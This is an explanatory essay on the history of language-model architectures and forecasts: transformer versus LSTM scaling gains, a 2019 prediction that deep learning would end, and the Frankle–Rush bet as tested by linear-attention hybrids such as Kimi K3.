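The gains also overlapped. The separately measured effects of all the changes from the LSTM to a modern transformer multiply to a gain of 21.7 times, but the changes together gave only 7.9 times. A forecaster who multiplies the improvements claimed in separate papers will overestimate their combined effect.

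### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

Another improvement whose value grew with scale came from how developers balanced model size against training text, not from architecture. A scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss falls as the model gets larger and is trained on more text. In a common form, the loss is *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the unavoidable loss. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget must choose between a larger model and more text.

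In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the computation would make the model 5.4 times larger and the training text only 1.9 times longer. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to test it.

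Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much computation the Kaplan rule wastes if the Chinchilla law is correct. At 10¹⁹ operations, the rule wastes about 1 percent. At 10²⁰, a developer following it uses about 1.2 times as much computation as necessary. That factor rises to 1.8 at 10²¹ and to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The mistake wasted little computation in the range where Kaplan's team worked, so it was hard to see in their results.

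### Where the 88 percent comes from

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the 2023 budget, all the improvements they counted made training 3,360 times more efficient than training an LSTM. The change from the LSTM to a transformer trained by the Kaplan rule accounts for a factor of 352, and the change to the Chinchilla rule accounts for a factor of 3.7. The remaining improvements, including mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parts for each token, account for a combined factor of about 2.6.

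Because these factors multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms, which add up:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 7.17 / 8.12 = 0.88

The two changes therefore account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The Chinchilla rule is a training recipe, so the architecture alone accounts for less, ln(352)/ln(3,360), or 72 percent.

These numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiment had less than half as many weights as the base transformer of 2017. Training it on 40 tokens of text per weight took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the budget of 2023 was some 60,000 times larger. Over that distance, a small error in the slopes greatly changes the result. When the researchers made the difference between the slopes 25 percent smaller or larger, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The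 two big changes still provided most of it. Kaplan's rule went wrong partly because his team had also extrapolated from small models.

The LSTM may also have been weaker than it needed to be. It had a single layer, although the researchers found that two layers did worse at every size they tried. They acknowledge that people spent years learning how to scale transformers, and that similar effort might improve the LSTM's slope. But the models processed passages of only 128 tokens, which probably favoured the LSTM, because a transformer's ability to use distant context matters more in longer texts.

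### Why other estimates differ

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times. They too argue that it grows with scale. But both ends of their range come from the 2017 translation results and compare the transformer with the ConvS2S ensemble. The lower end divides 77 by 3.3, which gives 23. They describe this as the result for French, but 77 is the training compute for German. The upper end divides 1,200 by 23, which gives 52. Much of the difference is the compute needed to train several models instead of one. The range overlaps with Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of 29 and 77 times, but it is weak support for them.

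The sharpest disagreement is with Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to 231 published language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which would mean a gain of 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023. They estimated the transformer's contribution at only 7.2 times (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to them, but that is close to the result of Hernandez and Brown's comparison with the system of 2014, which Ho and colleagues only cite.

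The two groups' estimates for the transformer differ by a factor of about 50 at similar amounts of compute, largely because of their different assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that a transformer lowers the loss by a fixed proportion at every size, so their estimate hardly changes with compute, rising from 6.6 times at 10²² operations to 7.2 times at 10²⁵. They also assumed that algorithms improve steadily with time. Since later models were also much larger, a benefit of using transformers at greater scale could appear in their results as general improvement over the years. Versions of their model in which the slopes could vary fitted the data nearly as well, so the published data can't establish whether the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

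A controlled experiment is better suited to measuring one change, as Ho and colleagues themselves say, so the evidence for a growing advantage is fairly good at the sizes Gundlach and colleagues tested. The figure of 352 is much less certain. It is also hard to check directly, because a direct test would require training an LSTM with hundreds of times the computation used to train a large transformer.

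Both groups agree that scale mattered a great deal. Training computation grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, and Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data. Comparing a 2016 LSTM with a 2018 transformer, they attribute 79 percent of the improvement to the larger model and 21 percent to better algorithms. They add that this may understate the transformer's contribution if its design made the larger models worth training.

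### What a test in 2017 could have revealed

The standard history is right that the change of architecture mattered a great deal, but it is misleading about when. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" reported translation gains of two points in one language and half a point in another, with impressively little training compute. Much of the effect came later, as the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold each year. If compute had stayed at 2017 levels, the transformer would have been a good translation system but perhaps not the foundation of a new industry.

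This makes a test at one size a poor guide to how any later design will compare with the transformer. Suppose a new design needs twice as much computation as the transformer at 10¹⁸ operations, but gains on it as fast as the transformer gained on the LSTM. It would match the transformer at a little over 10¹⁹ operations. Another design might need twice as much at every size and never catch up. The two designs would look the same at 10¹⁸ operations, and only training them at several sizes would tell them apart.

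## The 2019 forecast that deep learning's decade was ending

At the start of 2019, deep learning had led image recognition for a little over six years and the transformer was 18 months old. That January, in an MIT Technology Review article about what the history of AI implied for its future, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that the era of deep learning "may soon come to an end" (*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, 2019). She reported the view of Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, that the 2020s should be no different from earlier decades, each supposedly led by its own technique.

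The article contained a count of words in research papers and a list of techniques by decade. The forecast came almost entirely from the list.

### What the article counted

Researchers post papers on arXiv, an online archive, often before other scientists have reviewed them. Hao downloaded the abstracts of all 16,625 papers posted in its "artificial intelligence" section from 1993 to 18 November 2018 and tracked which words became more or less common.

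The biggest change was the shift from hand-written rules to machine learning in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Among the 100 most frequent words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" had some of the largest declines, while "data", "network" and "performance" had some of the largest increases. Hao then compared the share of papers that mentioned each of five approaches to machine learning: neural networks, Bayesian networks, Markov methods, support vector machines and evolutionary algorithms, which improve a set of candidate solutions by combining and mutating them. Neural networks moved clearly ahead of the others in the 2010s.

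The third trend was a rise in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. Hao traced it to October 2015, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo "defeated the world champion" at the board game Go. AlphaGo actually beat the European champion, Fan Hui, that month, and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. AlphaGo used deep neural networks to choose its moves, so the rise of reinforcement learning was partly a new use of deep learning and, like the other two trends, did not show researchers leaving it.

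Word counts are also a rough measure of what researchers believe, because they include abstracts that criticize a method as well as those that use it. Gary Marcus's well-known critique of deep learning, filed in arXiv's AI section in January 2018, would have added to deep learning's total.

Upload dates can also mislead. According to *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024), the AI section received 1,383 papers in 2013, with a median reference age of 18 years, but only 663 in 2014, with a median of 8.5 years. The most likely explanation is that people uploaded many old papers in 2013, which a count by upload date would treat as new research.

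### One technique per decade

The list appears near the end of Hao's article, just after a quotation from Domingos. The list is in her words, so it is unclear how much of it came from him. The table compares each entry with what else was happening at the time.

| Period | Technique in the list | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks | The perceptron attracted money and press coverage from 1958 | Symbolic AI was growing too, and two of the three main American neural network groups had moved on by about 1966 |
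| 1970s | Various symbolic approaches | They dominated the big AI laboratories and the textbooks | Pattern recognition and IBM's statistical work on speech continued outside the field's name |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based systems | Companies and governments invested heavily in them | They were a form of symbolic AI, and Mycin dates from the 1970s |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks | They changed how AI researchers handled uncertainty | Speech recognition relied mostly on hidden Markov models |
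| 2000s | Support vector machines | They led many practical uses of pattern recognition | A neural network set the record for reading digits in 2003 |
| 2010s | Neural networks | They took over image recognition, then speech and language | Support vector machines won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011 |

The entries for the 1970s and the 2010s are the most accurate. The entry for the 1960s is the weakest, because it assigns the whole decade to an approach that had rivals from the start and was struggling by mid-decade. The entry for the 1990s describes research within AI more accurately than it describes speech recognition.

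The entries also differ in scope. "Various symbolic approaches" covers a whole tradition, while a support vector machine is a single type of learning program. Moving from general symbolic programs to expert systems was a change within one tradition, but it counts as one change in the list, just like the move from symbolic AI to statistics. A rate of replacement computed from the list will therefore be too high.

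Hao's own findings conflict with the list. She wrote that "there was steady competition between all of these methods" through the 1990s and 2000s, the two decades that the list assigns to Bayesian networks and support vector machines. Her count also places the decline of rule-based work about ten years later than the list does. That delay may be overstated because the AI section covers expert systems, theorem proving and knowledge representation. Domingos also described a less regular pattern than a ten-year cycle, telling her that ideas compete in every decade and that "once in a while" everyone converges on one.

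The count could not have confirmed the cycle anyway, because its data begin in 1993, after the first three periods in the list had ended and while the fourth was under way. Hao acknowledged that the archive covered only the latest part of the field's history. At best, the data could show two changes in the leading method, from Bayesian networks to support vector machines and then to neural networks, and she found only the second.

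### The papers filed under other headings

The AI section was also an odd place to look for deep learning. It is meant for AI research other than machine learning, computer vision, language, robotics and systems of several agents, which all have sections of their own. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* gives the number of papers submitted to the four most relevant sections in 2018:

| arXiv section | Papers in 2018 | Share of the four |
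|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 1,442 | 9% |
| Language | 2,974 | 18% |
| Machine learning | 4,736 | 29% |
| Computer vision | 7,261 | 44% |

The three other sections received 14,971 papers in that one year, nearly as many as Hao collected to cover 25 years. Computer vision had been the largest AI subject on the archive since 2014, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019).

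Her sample was slightly broader than this suggests. Authors choose a main section for each paper and can also list it in others. The figures in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* imply that at most about 11,500 papers had AI as their main section by the end of 2018. The other 5,000 or so in Hao's collection probably had different main sections but were also listed under AI, and some of these would have been about deep learning. But the transformer paper was not among them, because Vaswani and colleagues listed it only under language and machine learning.

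Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had already published an analysis that avoided this problem. Its researchers searched papers from all sections of computer science for those about deep learning, using a program that finds groups of related words. Almost 20 percent of the papers from 2017 had a substantial deep learning component. Ten sections contained 94.5 percent of all the deep learning papers. The AI section did not have a high rate of adoption, and a quick look through it suggested more interest in symbolic and probabilistic methods.

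*Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018), a fuller study by the same group, does include AI among the five subjects where deep learning papers were concentrated. It counted a paper under every subject its authors had listed, which raises the count for AI because many people list it as a second choice. Both results suggest that a broader sample would have made deep learning look stronger in 2018.

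Five months before Hao's article, Klinger and colleagues used the same archive to make a very different historical comparison. They asked whether deep learning was a general purpose technology, like the steam engine or the electric motor, which should grow quickly, spread to new fields and influence work there. Deep learning's share of computer science papers had risen from 3 percent before 2012 to 15 percent afterwards, and almost every subject was using more of it. Deep learning papers averaged 6.2 citations a year, against 2.5 for the others.

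A forecaster who compared deep learning with the electric motor would have expected deep learning to last much longer than ten years. That comparison was also a guess from history, and a few years of fast growth could not prove it right. But unlike the list of decades, the comparison started from what researchers were doing with deep learning at the time.

### Hinton's call to start again

Hinton had also expected a change. In September 2017, he called for the field to abandon back-propagation. WPI, a university in Massachusetts, reported that he doubted whether the method worked enough like the human brain. According to Slashdot, he quoted the physicist Max Planck's line that science progresses "one funeral at a time", and he thought further progress would probably require entirely new methods.

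*Deep Learning*, Marcus's critique of January 2018, opened with part of Hinton's remark and a comment by François Chollet, a Google engineer who had written widely used neural network software. Chollet thought that for most problems where deep learning had brought dramatic improvements, such as vision and speech, it had reached "diminishing returns territory". This judgement was narrower than Hinton's and left room for large gains elsewhere, which came in language over the next few years.

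In October 2017 Hinton published a paper with his Google colleagues Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst on capsule networks, his own proposed replacement for part of the standard design. Convolutional networks usually keep only the strongest signal from each small region of an image and discard its exact position, so they may detect two eyes, a nose and a mouth without checking carefully that these are arranged as a face.

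A capsule is a group of units that together output a list of numbers, or vector. The vector's length represents how likely a part is to be present, and its direction represents properties such as the part's position, size and tilt. Each capsule uses its part to predict the properties of the whole object. A nose capsule and a mouth capsule, for example, both predict where the face is and which way it is turned. The network sends more of both capsules' output to the face capsule if their predictions agree, and less if they disagree. It repeats this adjustment a few times for every image.

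On the MNIST digits, the capsule network had an error rate of 0.25 percent, against 0.39 percent for a conventional network that the researchers trained for comparison. On small colour photographs, a combination of seven capsule networks got 10.6 percent wrong, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on that test. These early results were respectable, but capsules never displaced the leading designs.

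Sabour, Frosst and Hinton trained their network by back-propagation, the method Hinton had just proposed to throw away. He had therefore proposed two different replacements, one for the training method in his remarks and one for the architecture in the paper. Neither has happened in the way he hoped. He later became much more confident about the existing approach. In Hao's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2021), an interview with the same journalist, he said that deep learning would be able to do everything, though he still expected it to need some conceptual breakthroughs.

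### How firm the forecast was

Hao's text was more careful than the version that spread. She wrote that deep learning's era "may" end, and that researchers disagreed about whether an older technique would return or a new one would appear. Domingos did not name a successor either.

On the day of publication, the subheading in MIT Technology Review read that the era "is coming to an end". By January 2022, this had been changed to "may come to an end". Robitzki used the stronger wording as the headline of his Futurism article, *The Era of Deep Learning Is Coming to an End*. He also wrote that enthusiasm for machine learning research seemed to be dying down, which the count did not show. Readers of his article would have thought that an analysis of 16,625 papers had detected the start of a decline.

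### What happened in the 2020s

Deep learning expanded instead. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights that could perform many language tasks after seeing a few examples. Late that year DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network that also relies on attention, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In September 2024 it released o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Reinforcement learning, the third trend Hao had counted, had continued as a way of training transformers. In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks.

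MIT Technology Review's 2026 list of the ten things that mattered most in AI included "LLMs+", which TechTarget (2026) summarised as the idea that large language models will be followed by more large language models. In October, arXiv, the archive Hao had used, limited each person to two submissions a month in response to a surge of papers that it linked to AI. Its AI section lists more than 19,000 papers for 2026 alone, more than she found for the whole period from 1993 to 2018. As of December 2026, no other approach has replaced deep learning at the frontier.

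One reason may be that investment in the leading technique makes it harder to displace, an effect Etched was counting on for the transformer. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* lists such economies of scale among the reasons to expect AI research to narrow. The list of decades does not account for this effect, because it gives every technique the same ten years. The effect does not guarantee that a technique will last, though. Expert systems lost their place despite having companies, specialised machines and government programmes behind them in the 1980s.

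Whether the forecast failed depends on how literally one takes it. If it meant that a different technique would dominate the 2020s, as in each earlier decade on the list, it can no longer come true, because deep learning has led for almost seven of the ten years. If it meant only that deep learning would lose its lead before 2030, it could still come true in the three years left. If the list had named architectures instead, with convolutional networks and LSTMs as the leaders of the 2010s, a forecast that others would replace them in the 2020s would have been largely right.

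## The wager on whether attention would still lead in 2027

In 2022, when the transformer had led language processing for about five years, two researchers bet on whether it would still lead on 1 January 2027. Jonathan Frankle of Harvard bet that it would, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech bet against him. As of early December 2026, Frankle is close to winning.

The main challenge to the transformer has come from linear attention, which keeps a running memory of fixed size instead of a record of every token. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that uses linear attention in about three of every four attention layers. Closed models from American companies still score higher, and their designs are secret. If those designs resemble Kimi K3's, the bet could depend on whether such a model counts as a transformer.

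### What Frankle and Rush bet

The proposition appears in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market that copies the bet. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" holds the state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks" in language processing on the due date. Unlike Vapnik's "no one" in 1995, this wording allows exceptions. Frankle could still win if a rival architecture led on several benchmarks, and the word "like" leaves room for a modified transformer.

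Rush explained his side in a 2022 interview with Chris Potts on the CS224U podcast. He had just written a talk on how transformers had changed in five years and concluded that their core had not changed in any important way. Code from 2017 was still close to what people used. He wondered whether that would still be true in another five years.

Rush also had a challenger in mind, a state-space model called S4, which was doing well on various tests. A state-space model keeps a list of numbers, *h*, as its memory. At each step it multiplies the old memory by one grid of numbers, *A*, and adds the new input, *x*, multiplied by another, *B*, so *h*ₜ = *Ah*ₜ₋₁ + *Bx*ₜ. Rush thought S4 was arguably more like a recurrent network, the family that includes the LSTM, than a transformer.

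Yet by October 2022 Rush expected to lose, and he made a good case for Frankle's side. People who train very large models have to plan years ahead, so they avoid major changes even if a better architecture exists. He also expected chip makers to build for the transformer, which would make alternatives harder to explore. Etched later counted on this effect. Rush had made the bet because he was optimistic about science and wanted to believe that someone like Albert Gu, who worked on S4 in a lab with a fairly small budget, could invent something radically new.

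Rush and Frankle had not settled what counts as a transformer. When Potts asked about diffusion models, Rush said he would have to talk to Frankle about one made mostly of attention layers. A trader on Manifold later asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported that they count as transformers if their experts are transformers.

### What attention costs on a long text

A transformer layer runs many copies of the attention operation, called heads, side by side. For token *t*, a head with full attention computes this output, leaving out the scaling step:

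*o*ₜ = Σⱼ exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ⱼ)

Here *q*ₜ is the query of token *t*, *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are the key and value of token *j*, and both sums run from the first token to token *t*. A text of *n* tokens therefore needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons. To avoid recalculating the keys and values, the model stores them in a cache that grows with the text. Dubach estimates that a model with 70 billion weights needs a cache of about 320 gigabytes for a million tokens, more than most hardware can hold.

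Linear attention removes the exponential and the division, which leaves *o*ₜ = Σⱼ (*q*ₜ · *k*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ. Every term now contains the same query as a plain multiplier, so the model can add up the products of values and keys first and multiply by the query at the end. It needs only the running total, a grid of numbers called *S*:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ  and  *o*ₜ = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ

The term *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ is a grid containing each number in the value multiplied by each number in the key. After adding this grid to *S*, the model can discard the key and the value.

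The table shows this calculation for one head whose keys and values each contain 128 numbers, the size Moonshot has used. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adding a token takes about 7 × 128² operations under Kimi K3's version of linear attention.

| | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention: comparisons to read the text | 500,500 | about 500 billion |
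| Full attention: numbers stored | 256,000 | 256 million |
| Full attention: operations to add one more token | about 512,000 | about 512 million |
| Linear attention: memory updates to read the text | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Linear attention: numbers stored | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Linear attention: operations to add one more token | about 115,000 | about 115,000 |

At a million tokens, linear attention stores about 16,000 times fewer numbers than standard attention, though few users would notice the savings at 1,000 tokens. These savings matter more now that models process whole collections of documents and generate long chains of reasoning than they did when models processed a few pages at a time.

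Clever programming is unlikely to make full attention run with this little computation, so a more efficient method has to compute something different. Dubach cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the computation full attention requires must grow with the square of the length, unless a foundational conjecture in complexity theory is false.

### Why a fixed-size memory loses exact recall

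A tiny memory makes it easiest to see what linear attention loses. Suppose each key has two numbers and each value is a single number, so *S* is a pair. The model stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), so *S* is (5, 7). Querying with (1, 0) gives 5 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 5, as it should.

Now the model stores the value 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8). This adds (6, 8), so *S* becomes (11, 15). Querying with (1, 0) now gives 11 instead of 5, because the new key overlaps with the old ones and this mixes their values. Full attention would have kept the three pairs separate. With a strong query such as (20, 0), the three scores are 20, 0 and 12, the first value gets 99.97 percent of the weight, and the answer is 5.00.

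The first two keys did not interfere because they were at right angles. If each key is a list of 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can all be at right angles to one another, so a head that reads a million tokens has to let some keys overlap or forget some of them.

The delta rule reduces the damage. The model first looks up what the memory already returns for the new key, then stores only the difference between that and the new value. In the example, the memory (5, 7) returns 8.6 for (0.6, 0.8), so the model adds only the missing 1.4, and *S* becomes (5.84, 8.12). The third key now returns exactly 10, and the first returns 5.84, which is wrong by much less than before.

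### RetNet, Mamba and the rules for forgetting

Microsoft researchers presented RetNet in July 2023 as a successor to the transformer, and Gu and Tri Dao followed with Mamba in December. Both let old information fade. RetNet multiplies its memory by a fixed number slightly below 1 at each token. If that number is 0.99, an item keeps 37 percent of its strength after 100 tokens and almost none after 1,000. Mamba's update depends on the text, so it can keep some passages longer than others.

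Later designs combined fading with the delta rule. In the table, α is the share of the memory kept at each step, and β sets how strongly the model writes to it.

| Method | New memory | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | *S* + *vk*ᵀ | |
| RetNet | α*S* + β*vk*ᵀ | Fading at a fixed rate |
| Mamba-2 | α*S* + β*vk*ᵀ, with α set by the text | Fading that depends on the text |
| DeltaNet | *S* + β(*v* − *Sk*)*k*ᵀ | Correcting what the memory already returns |
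| Gated DeltaNet | α*S* + β(*v* − α*Sk*)*k*ᵀ | Fading and correction together |
| Kimi Delta Attention | As above, with a separate α for each number in the key | Forgetting some features faster than others |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced the last of these, Kimi Delta Attention, for Moonshot in *Kimi Linear*. They tested the methods on small two-layer networks. One task was to repeat a random sequence backwards, which is hard for a fixed-size memory because nothing in the sequence can be guessed. Another was to recall which value had followed a given letter. On texts of 256 to 2,048 tokens, Kimi Delta Attention was the most accurate of the linear methods, and Mamba-2 failed every task. These are the developer's own tests, and two-layer networks may not show what a large Mamba model can do.

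Still, pure Mamba and RetNet models did not reach the frontier, and developers began to combine their linear-time layers with full attention. In these hybrids, the linear-time layers do most of the processing with less compute than full attention would need, and a few full-attention layers retrieve exact details.

### MiniMax's move to linear attention and back

The Chinese company MiniMax was early to combine linear and full attention in a large model. Its MiniMax-01 had 456 billion weights, of which it used 45.9 billion for each token, and it could process texts of up to four million tokens. It had seven layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. The linear layers used a method called lightning attention, which has no delta rule.

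In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, which used full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) explained that efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it could definitively beat full attention in a real product. Sun, the head of M2's pre-training, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the team was still working on efficient attention.

The cheaper variants' weakness was hard to see in standard tests. When MiniMax explained its decision for LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running models, it began with the difference between benchmarks and reality. According to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, these variants did badly at multi-hop reasoning, which means connecting clues from different parts of a long document, and the weakness appeared at larger scale. MiniMax also tested a hybrid with sliding-window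 attention, in which a token draws only on nearby tokens. Raschka singles out this test in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* because many other recent models mix full attention with cheaper layers.

This evidence against linear attention deserves weight because it came from a company that had wanted the method to work. But MiniMax had used full attention in one of every eight layers and an older update rule, so its result did not rule out a hybrid with more full attention and a better memory.

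MiniMax has since left full attention again. Its M3 model uses sparse attention, which keeps every token in the cache but uses only some of them at each step. MiniMax says M3 reads 9 times as fast as M2 and writes 15 times as fast with a million tokens of text. Because sparse attention doesn't blend tokens together as linear attention does, the model can still look up an exact detail if it selects the right tokens.

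### Kimi Linear against full attention

On 30 October 2025, the day MiniMax published its explanation, Zhang and colleagues released the paper on Kimi Linear, a hybrid with three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of full attention. The paper reports that Kimi Linear is the first hybrid to outperform full attention in a fair comparison.

Moonshot trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Each has 48 billion weights, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. One used full attention throughout, another was a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, and the third was Kimi Linear. The table gives some of their scores from the paper *Kimi Linear*, measured before any training to follow instructions.

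| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (finding details in long texts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long texts) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of all the long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

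Kimi Linear won most of the comparisons, usually by a few points, and lost some. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid did worse than full attention on long texts, as MiniMax's experience would suggest. The small change to the forgetting rule apparently explains why Kimi Linear did better than that hybrid.

Transformers usually give their attention layers explicit information about how far apart tokens are. Kimi Linear leaves it out because its linear layers read in order and can keep track of position themselves. When Moonshot put the usual position information back, the long-text average fell to 51.8, slightly below full attention. Kimi Linear's advantage on long texts therefore depended on both using linear layers and leaving out the position information.

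Moonshot also varied the mix of layers in a smaller model. It measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Perplexity on new text was 5.77 with full attention only, 5.66 with equal numbers of linear and full layers, 5.65 with three linear layers to one, 5.70 with seven to one (the ratio MiniMax had used), and 5.82 with fifteen to one. The best mix beat full attention by about 2 percent, but the mix with the most linear layers did slightly worse than full attention.

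The speed gains are much larger, but only for long texts. Kimi Linear processed prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens no faster than full attention, but at a million tokens it was 2.9 times as fast. According to Moonshot's summary of *Kimi Linear*, it also generated each token 6.3 times as fast at that length, partly because a smaller cache lets a chip handle more requests at once.

All these numbers come from Moonshot, the company that designed Kimi Linear. For a series of five smaller models, Moonshot tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them for Kimi Linear. This favored full attention, but Kimi Linear still came out ahead. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to have grown with scale, but training computation grew only about ninefold from the smallest of these five models to the largest, which is too narrow a range to show reliably whether Kimi Linear's advantage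 would grow or shrink.

Another developer has since tested part of the design. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, in models with 5 to 15 billion weights, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised scores by 5 points on MMLU-Pro and by 2 to 6 points on mathematics. This supports Moonshot's choice of linear layer but does not test the more important claim that the hybrid beats full attention.

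### From Qwen3.5 to Kimi K3

Other Chinese developers were moving in the same direction. Alibaba's Qwen team used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next and released another hybrid, Qwen3.5, in February 2026. By July, hfviewer (2026), a site that had traced the designs of more than 2,400 models, was calling linear attention the industry's loudest trend.

Kimi K3 uses the hybrid at a much larger scale. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), says 104 billion of them are active for each token, about 35 times as many as in Kimi Linear. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention, according to the description Kimi published with the weights.

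Kimi (2026) announced that K3 outperformed every other model it tested except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading closed models of the time. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a technical analysis by codepointer, says no other model with downloadable weights came close. These results are good evidence that a model made mostly of linear-attention layers can be very capable. MiniMax had seen problems appear with scale, but K3 is far larger than MiniMax-01.

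K3 does not show how much the linear layers helped. Moonshot says K3 improves about 2.5 times as efficiently with added computation as its predecessor, K2, but it credits that figure to all the changes together, including a new mixture of experts and better training data. Nobody has published a version of K3 with full attention throughout.

The practical savings are also smaller than the formulas suggest. K3's 24 full-attention layers still compare every token with all earlier ones, so the computation needed to read a text grows with the square of its length, at about a quarter of the former rate. The linear layers need extra memory in use. When two requests start with the same text, a provider wants to reuse its work on that text, but a running memory cannot be rewound to the point where the requests differ. Chen and colleagues report that the serving software vLLM therefore saves a copy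 of the memory about every 32,000 tokens, or about 30 copies for a million tokens.

Chen and colleagues also report two reasons that Jianlin, a prominent Moonshot researcher, gave for keeping the full-attention layers. Moonshot had not found anything better, and it did not want to make too many changes at once. Rush had predicted this kind of caution in 2022, but he was less right about how much it would hold people back, since Moonshot went from a 48-billion-weight trial to a 2.8-trillion-weight product in nine months.

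In August 2026 Chen and colleagues suspected that a future model such as Kimi K4 would replace the remaining full-attention layers. Moonshot replaced them sooner, in K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that those 24 layers use sparse attention. For each token, a small trained component picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for the layer to draw on, about 490 times fewer than full attention would use at the end of a million-token text.

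K3.1 Pro therefore has no full-attention layers in the usual sense. If the bet had been about full attention, the model would be a strong candidate for Rush's side.

### Whether Kimi K3 is "Transformer-like"

One can argue that K3 is not a transformer because it brings back the recurrence that the 2017 design dropped. Most of its layers carry a running memory from one token to the next, with a forgetting mechanism that Chen and colleagues trace to the LSTM. K3 also depends on these layers for information about word order. S4, the model that led Rush to bet, had the same kind of memory, and its update rule belongs to the same mathematical family as that of Kimi Delta Attention. If someone had described K3 to Rush in 2022, he could reasonably have called it the qualitatively different architecture he was hoping for.

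The argument on the other side is that K3 kept nearly everything else. Like the 2017 transformer, it alternates between layers that mix information across tokens and layers that process each token separately. Its linear-attention layers still use queries, keys and values. Moonshot's own tests suggest that the full-attention layers still matter, because a hybrid gets worse when it has too little full attention. K3 also uses attention in a new place. Each layer scores the outputs of earlier blocks of layers and draws most on those with the highest scores, whereas an ordinary transformer adds all the outputs together. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), an analysis of this feature by other researchers, still describes K3 as having "93 Transformer layers".

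People who write prediction markets have tried to define more exactly what separates a transformer from a successor, and several of their definitions would group K3 with transformers. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts any model that mixes information between tokens mostly through attention, and explicitly includes linear attention. Manifold's *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer*, which resolved to "no" at the end of 2024, required a successor to have no self-attention layers at all. K3 would have failed that test because it has 24 full-attention layers.

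"Transformer-like" is a looser phrase than "transformer", and Rush has already interpreted it broadly enough to include mixtures of experts. By that standard K3 probably counts, as a case of the transformer absorbing new methods rather than being replaced by them. But K3 shows how much a model can change and still be called a transformer. A forecaster who wanted to know whether language models would still work as they did in 2022 would learn little from Frankle's victory.

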